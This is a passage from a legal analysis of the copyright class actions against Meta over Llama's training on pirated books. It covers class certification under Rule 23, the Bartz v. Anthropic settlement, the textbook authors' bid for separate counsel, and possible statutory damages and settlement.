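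Hixson's point about other companies' models could also weaken the dilution theory. Many of the AI-written books on Amazon probably came from ChatGPT or Claude. If plaintiffs may count only the books that people wrote with Llama, the harm will look much smaller. The publishers can reasonably answer that, under the fourth fair use factor, courts consider both what the defendant did and what would happen if similar conduct became widespread. They can then cite the books from other models as evidence of what happens when many companies train on copyrighted works.

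Hixson decided only that these plaintiffs had not justified making two outside companies hand over their records. He did not reject that argument as a matter of law. The publishers can still use public studies of the book market, although these rarely show which model wrote a book.

### Strike 3's suit over torrented films

In July 2025, Strike 3 Holdings, a producer of adult films, also sued Meta in the Northern District of California. Strike 3 alleges that Meta downloaded its films through torrents to train generative AI models. The case is before Judge Eumi Lee, who is also hearing the authors' suit against Google.

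Meta argued that the evidence was too weak to hold it responsible for the downloads. At a hearing in February 2026, Lee replied that Strike 3's many pages of exhibits could "arguably go beyond mere coincidence", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seems Leery of Meta’s Bid to Toss Porn Copyright Suit* (2026). In June, she refused to dismiss the suit. Law360's *Meta Must Face Porn Studio's IP Suit Over AI Training* reports that she found the allegations sufficient to infer a "coordinated effort" by Meta to gather data. She also reasoned that the use of Meta's corporate internet addresses made personal entertainment a less likely reason for the downloads.

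The publishers have stronger evidence than Strike 3, which had to infer from internet addresses that Meta was behind the downloads. They can quote Meta's own employees discussing LibGen. If Lee found Strike 3's allegations sufficient, Meta would have little chance of getting the publishers' main torrenting claim dismissed for failing to plausibly link the company to the downloads. Chhabria does not have to follow her, but he already has much of the evidence from *Kadrey*. The ruling helps the publishers less against Zuckerberg, since showing that the company coordinated the downloads does not show that he ordered them.

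An attachment to Strike 3's complaint also gave the *Kadrey* authors a lead, because it listed torrenting that Meta had not disclosed to them. In October 2025, Meta confirmed that a former contractor was involved but declined to search his records because it believed he had been torrenting for himself. The authors cited Lee's reasoning about corporate addresses when they asked Chhabria to order the search.

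## Who represents the class, and the prospects of settlement

At least four proposed class actions over Llama are before Judge Chhabria, and many authors fall into more than one. A Cengage textbook author could belong to the publishers' class, the *Kadrey* class and the class of textbook authors in *Sullivan v. Meta*. There is no report that Chhabria has certified any of these classes. Whoever leads a class decides what evidence to gather and negotiates any settlement, so the textbook authors are already disputing the publishers' claim to represent them.

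### The Rule 23 tests

The publishers will have to prove that their class meets every requirement of Rule 23. The first four below apply to all class actions, and the last two to a class that seeks damages.

- Numerosity: the class has too many members for each to join the suit. Meta is unlikely to dispute this.
- Commonality: at least one important question has the same answer for everyone. Whether Meta uploaded files while torrenting is a good candidate, since it downloaded the books in bulk.
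- Typicality: the named plaintiffs' claims resemble those of the other members.
- Adequacy: the named plaintiffs and their lawyers have no serious conflict of interest with the other members.
- Predominance: the common questions outweigh those that need a separate answer for each member or work.
- Superiority: a class action is better than the alternatives, and a court could manage one.

In the *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, the publishers assert that they meet all of these requirements and have "no interests antagonistic to those of the Class". They also want the court to certify a class for an injunction. That class does not require predominance, but the publishers need the damages class to recover money for each work.

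Adequacy and predominance will be the hardest to prove. In 2013 a federal judge in New York, Louis Stanton, refused to certify a class of copyright owners suing YouTube. He called copyright claims "poor candidates for class-action treatment", because each owner has to prove ownership and infringement separately. In July 2026, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín was also inclined to refuse certification, in a suit that accuses Meta of hosting advertisements for infringing products. She doubted that common issues outweighed the questions about each advertisement, according to Daily Journal's *Meta poised to defeat class certification in copyright suit* (2026). Eleven days later, she approved the *Bartz* class settlement.

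### Who owns each work

Several people can own rights in one book. A novelist may license print and ebook rights to a publisher and keep the rest, while a textbook author often transfers the whole copyright in return for royalties. Only the owner of a right can sue for its infringement. The publishers avoid much of this difficulty by including in the class anyone who owns all or part of a copyright, but someone would still have to read the contracts to determine how to divide any money.

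Meta could challenge Hachette and Macmillan on the training claim by citing Chhabria's finding in *Kadrey* about who holds AI training rights. They have a good response on the torrenting claims, because a pirated ebook is a copy of the kind of product they have the exclusive right to sell.

Journal articles raise a different problem. A publisher can register several issues of a journal together, but as Authors Alliance points out, the registration covers an article only if it first appeared in that issue and the publisher fully owned the article when it applied. Scholars commonly post a preprint months earlier, and if that counts as first publication, the registration may not cover the article. The court might have to check the history of every article, which would make it hard to show predominance.

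That objection is serious, but it could shrink the class without defeating it entirely. Lawyers disagree about whether posting a text online counts as publication, and the journal version may contain new material. The publishers could also limit the class to articles whose registrations are easy to verify. They will need an answer for open-access articles too. Many carry Creative Commons licences, which let anyone copy them under certain conditions, so Meta could argue that the owners had authorised the copying.

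Scholars may get nothing for their journal articles. Most receive no royalties for them, so a scholar who transferred the copyright to Elsevier probably isn't a beneficial owner and would fall outside the class. Scholars who kept part of their copyright could be members, but none of the named plaintiffs is a scholar suing over journal articles. Scholars' interests may also differ from Elsevier's. In 2011 Judge Denny Chin rejected a class settlement over Google Books, partly because academic authors objected that the named plaintiffs did not share their interest in wide access to their work.

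### Whether one fair use ruling can cover every work

Two of the four fair use factors look much the same across the class, because Meta had one purpose in training on the books and generally copied them whole. The nature of the work varies more, but Chhabria gave that factor little weight in *Kadrey*.

Market harm is the main difficulty. Chhabria expected dilution to hurt some kinds of books much more than others, so proof of lost sales for romance novels would be weak evidence of harm to anatomy textbooks. The publishers could ask for subclasses by type of work, each with its own expert evidence. That seems workable for broad groups such as textbooks, genre fiction and journals, but it works less well for trade nonfiction, which includes both gardening guides and memoirs.

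They could also ask him to certify only some of the claims. The uploading claim is best suited to certification, because a free pirated copy can replace the sale of almost any book, whatever its genre. The publishers would still have to identify which works Meta uploaded.

Chhabria can put off the problem by deciding fair use for the named plaintiffs first, as he did in *Kadrey*. In 2013 the Second Circuit similarly set aside certification of the authors' class in the Google Books case so that the trial judge could consider fair use first. If the publishers won at that stage, they would seek certification with a favourable ruling on at least some kinds of work.

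### How Bartz became a class action

*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows how a judge can make a class of copyright owners manageable. The three authors first proposed classes that left out publishers, even where an author had assigned every right to the publisher. Judge Alsup questioned this at the hearing and suggested including everyone who owned the exclusive right to reproduce a work (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). He certified a class along those lines on 17 July 2025.

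By then he had ruled that keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not fair use, so the hardest question had the same answer for every member of the class. He limited the class to two pirate collections with usable catalogues, LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, and refused to certify one for Books3 because its files were too hard to identify.

The publishers borrowed much of the *Bartz* definition, including the registration deadlines, but made their class far broader.

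| | *Bartz* | Publishers' suit | *Sullivan* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Authors and publishers | Authors and publishers | Textbook authors |
| Works | Books | Books and journal articles | Textbooks |
| Conduct | Downloading two pirate collections | Torrenting, web scraping, uploading and training | Torrenting, uploading and training |
| Number of works | 482,460 | Unknown | Unknown; allegedly about 25% of the works Meta copied |
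| Class certified | Yes | No | No |

If Chhabria follows Alsup, the publishers' claims over Books3 and web scrapes will be the first to fail. It is much harder to compile a list of works from a billion scraped web pages than from Books3. The claims over LibGen have a better chance, since the court could reuse much of the work that produced the *Bartz* list.

That list also gives a rough idea of how large the class might be. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies, but only 482,460 works remained after the parties removed duplicates and ineligible books. Meta used LibGen too, so the number of eligible books in its case may be similar. Journal articles could add many more works.

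### The Bartz settlement

Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion less than six weeks after Alsup certified the class, with a trial due that December. The settlement comes to about $3,100 per eligible work before legal fees, though the Associated Press (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per book. In return, the class gave up its claims over Anthropic's past downloading and use of the listed books, but not claims over Claude's outputs, according to AI Law Wiki. Anthropic did not get a licence for future training.

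The owners of each work have to share the payment for it. For most trade and university press books, the default was an equal split between author and publisher. Textbooks had no default, and claimants had to state the share they thought their contracts entitled them to.

Owners claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3%, a very high rate for a class action. Pawlak (2026), in *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, reports that Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case from Alsup, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 and overruled all 53 objections. The owners of 1,802 works, about 0.4% of the total, had opted out.

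The judge in the Anthropic settlement awarded the lawyers $101.6 million of the $187.5 million they requested, according to Daily Journal's *Anthropic settlement wins final approval; judge reduces lawyers' fee request by $86M* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several appeals followed. At least two challenge only the fees, according to Mealey's *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026). Those two shouldn't threaten the settlement itself, but a successful appeal against its terms could, and any appeal may delay payment.

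The class lawyers in *Bartz v Anthropic* did not expect payments to begin before the end of 2026, even without an appeal. Pawlak (2026) explains in an article for textbook authors that members will receive roughly 70% in a first stage and 30% in a second, because Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027. There is no report that anyone has been paid yet.

Authors Alliance complains that nobody outside the process can check how the money is divided. It calculates that spending 30 minutes on each of 440,000 claims would take 220,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work for one person. At $100 an hour, this would cost $22 million, only about 1.5% of the settlement, and many claims need little checking because the owners agree. But the criticism about secrecy is fair, particularly when publishers and authors disagree about what a contract means.

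### The textbook authors' case for separate lawyers

When Kenneth Saladin tried to join the publishers' suit in New York, he argued that they could not represent textbook authors fairly. His lawyer, Slarskey (2026), gave the reasons in a letter to Judge Castel. The strongest is that every dollar a publisher keeps comes out of the author's share, because the court awards damages for each work without deciding how the two should divide them. The named plaintiffs are five publishers, one novelist and the novelist's company. Slarskey also said that the plaintiffs' law firms had longstanding ties to publishers.

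He relied heavily on *Bartz*. He said that lawyers for the publishers, including some who now represent the plaintiffs against Meta, took part in the early mediation there, while textbook authors had no separate representation and joined only later rounds. As a result, he said, authors had to complete extra steps before they could be paid, which favoured publishers with more staff and experience.

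During the *Bartz* claims process, a major educational publisher also emailed its authors, telling them that in many cases they should claim only their sales royalty rate, such as 10%. On a $3,000 payment, that would leave an author with $300, against $1,500 under an equal split. The publisher warned authors against seeking outside help and urged them to agree quickly to "avoid delays", according to a passage in Saladin's proposed complaint that Authors Alliance quotes. In December 2025 the Textbook and Academic Authors Association filed a *Notice of Motion and Motion to Intervene and for Curative Communication* (2025), asking the court to step in with a curative communication, which is a notice that corrects misleading information sent to class members.

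Saladin and his co-plaintiffs filed *Sullivan* on 2 July 2026. According to their *Class Action Complaint* (2026), all six authors have published with Elsevier, Cengage, McGraw Hill or a Macmillan subsidiary. They are therefore suing Meta over books that their own publishers could also claim for.

The authors probably did not wait for Castel to consider certification because their time to sue was running out. They say they could not have known about Meta's copying until the *Kadrey* suit on 7 July 2023. If so, the three-year limit would have expired five days after they filed. A pending class action normally pauses the limit for members who later sue individually, but the Supreme Court held in *China Agritech v. Resh* (2018) that it does not pause the limit for a new class action. If the authors had waited and Castel had then refused certification, they might have lost the chance to lead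 their own class.

They also argue that textbook sales need different evidence. An instructor chooses the book but the student pays for it, so the student has a strong reason to accept an adequate free substitute. By contrast, they say, someone who wants a J. K. Rowling novel will not accept one by another author or a machine.

The comparison helps textbook authors but is awkward for Hachette and Turow, who need to show that AI-generated fiction does compete with theirs. It is also evidence of a conflict over how to argue the case, apart from any dispute over money. But students may be less free to switch than the comparison suggests. If a course uses the problems in an assigned edition, or homework software sold with it, a chatbot's explanation of calculus won't replace the book.

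### The dispute over interim class counsel

The textbook authors asked Chhabria to appoint their lawyers as interim class counsel for a subclass. Rule 23(g) lets a judge appoint lawyers to act for a proposed class before certification. The judge considers how much work the lawyers have done on the claims, their experience, their knowledge of the law and the resources they can commit.

Chhabria invited the publishers to respond at a conference on 25 September, the same day that Castel transferred their case. They filed their opposition on 6 October. According to PayAuthors' *Publishers suing Meta oppose textbook authors' bid* (2026), they argued that:

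- the request was premature, because courts normally appoint class counsel at certification, which was at least fifteen months away in *Sullivan*;
- any conflict over dividing the money was speculative until there was money to divide;
- authors and publishers would "rise or fall together" in proving infringement;
- their own class already included textbook authors, and their complaint already alleged substitution and market dilution.

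The third argument is mostly right. Proving that Meta copied a textbook unlawfully would help both its author and its publisher, and publishers hold sales data that individual authors lack. Cengage and McGraw Hill sell textbooks, so they also have good reason to prove harm to that market.

Their argument about money is weaker. The parties to a class settlement usually negotiate how to divide the fund before anyone pays into it, so waiting until the money exists may be too late. In a 2011 case about freelance writers' articles in electronic databases, the Second Circuit rejected a settlement because owners of unregistered works had no separate representative when the parties agreed to pay them less. That decision does not bind Chhabria, but the problem it identified is close to the textbook authors' complaint about *Bartz*.

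The *Kadrey* authors also opposed the motion. PayAuthors' *Kadrey authors also oppose textbook authors' bid* (2026) reports that they called *Sullivan* "a repackaged version of the Kadrey cases" and said nobody had shown a fundamental conflict. They cited *Bartz* as proof that authors and publishers could share a class and each work's proceeds. (Their filing also says that summary judgment briefs in *Kadrey* are due on 16 December, five days later than in the June schedule.)

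Authors Alliance says the dispute is over who controls the case and profits from it. Both groups of opponents would lose influence if the textbook authors had their own lawyers, and the lawyers on every side want a share of any fees, but these interests don't make either side wrong about the conflict.

In 2017, a judge in this court denied a motion to appoint interim class counsel in a consolidated advertising case but left the lawyers free to try again, according to Midpage's *Tyler Barnett PR, LLC v. Facebook Inc*. The argument for an appointment is stronger here because several groups of lawyers want to represent the same authors in separate suits. Meta could settle with whichever group would accept the least, and the deal could end the others' claims. Having all the cases before one judge reduces that risk, since he would have to approve the deal.

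Shortly before the hearing, the textbook authors seemed to be reconsidering their motion. The parties asked to delay the briefing, saying this would avoid unnecessary work if the authors withdrew it. According to PayAuthors, Chhabria refused on 9 October because the request was late and the other plaintiffs had already prepared their oppositions. He gave the textbook authors a week to reply and kept the hearing on 29 October.

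There is no report of what happened at the hearing, or of a ruling or withdrawal. The most likely outcome was a denial without prejudice, which both groups of opponents wanted. Chhabria could still require authors to have separate lawyers before any settlement talks, which would address the conflict when it begins to affect the outcome.

### What the damages could be

The Copyright Act sets statutory damages at $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, regardless of the number of copies or owners, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. A jury can choose any amount within the range. Removing copyright management information carries separate damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation.

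Suppose the class included 500,000 works and Meta lost on copyright infringement for all of them. The minimum award would be $375 million and the maximum $15 billion, or $75 billion if the jury found that Meta infringed every work willfully. At the *Bartz* rate of about $3,100 per work, the total would be roughly $1.55 billion. These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows how many works qualify and Meta may win on fair use. A judge could also reduce an enormous award as unconstitutionally excessive.

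The count could be much smaller for journals, because the Act treats all the parts of a compilation as one work for statutory damages. Meta could argue that a journal issue containing twenty articles warrants one award instead of twenty. Elsevier could reply that it sells articles individually. The Ninth Circuit gives weight to whether each part has independent economic value, so that argument is reasonable, but registering the articles together would not help Elsevier.

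### The prospects of a settlement

There is no report of settlement talks, mediation or a licensing deal between Meta and the publishers or Turow. The latest dated source on the Meta cases is a PayAuthors report of 29 October 2026. Talks are usually confidential, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that none have taken place.

Meta is under much less pressure to settle than Anthropic was. Anthropic had lost on fair use for its pirated library, faced a certified class and had a trial date a few months away. Meta has won on training and faces no certified class, and the court may not certify one in the publishers' suit until after summary judgment. Meta can also afford to wait, having made a profit of about $62 billion in 2024. A settlement the size of *Bartz* would cost it about nine days' profit.

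The small cost could also make settling attractive. If Meta thinks the uploading evidence could lead to billions in damages for willful infringement, it might pay $1.5 billion to end that risk. But it would want a release from everyone with a claim, and the overlapping classes make that hard to get. A deal with the publishers alone would leave Meta exposed to claims from authors outside their class and from anyone who opted out.

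Meta could instead settle with the five publishers and Turow individually. Before certification, named plaintiffs can generally give up their own claims without binding anyone else. Meta might combine such a deal with licences for future training, which the publishers probably want more than a single payment. Most other class members would get nothing but would keep their own claims.

Licensing the whole class would be harder. Chin rejected the Google Books settlement partly because it would have let Google sell books in future unless their owners objected. A class settlement with Meta would therefore probably resemble the one in *Bartz*, paying for past copying without permitting future copying.

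The summary judgment hearing on 25 February 2027 and Entrepreneur Media's trial in May could affect the prospects of settlement. If Chhabria accepts another plaintiff's evidence of market dilution, or a jury finds that Meta uploaded books willfully, the publishers could demand much more. If Meta wins again, it will have little reason to offer them close to the *Bartz* rate before an appeal.
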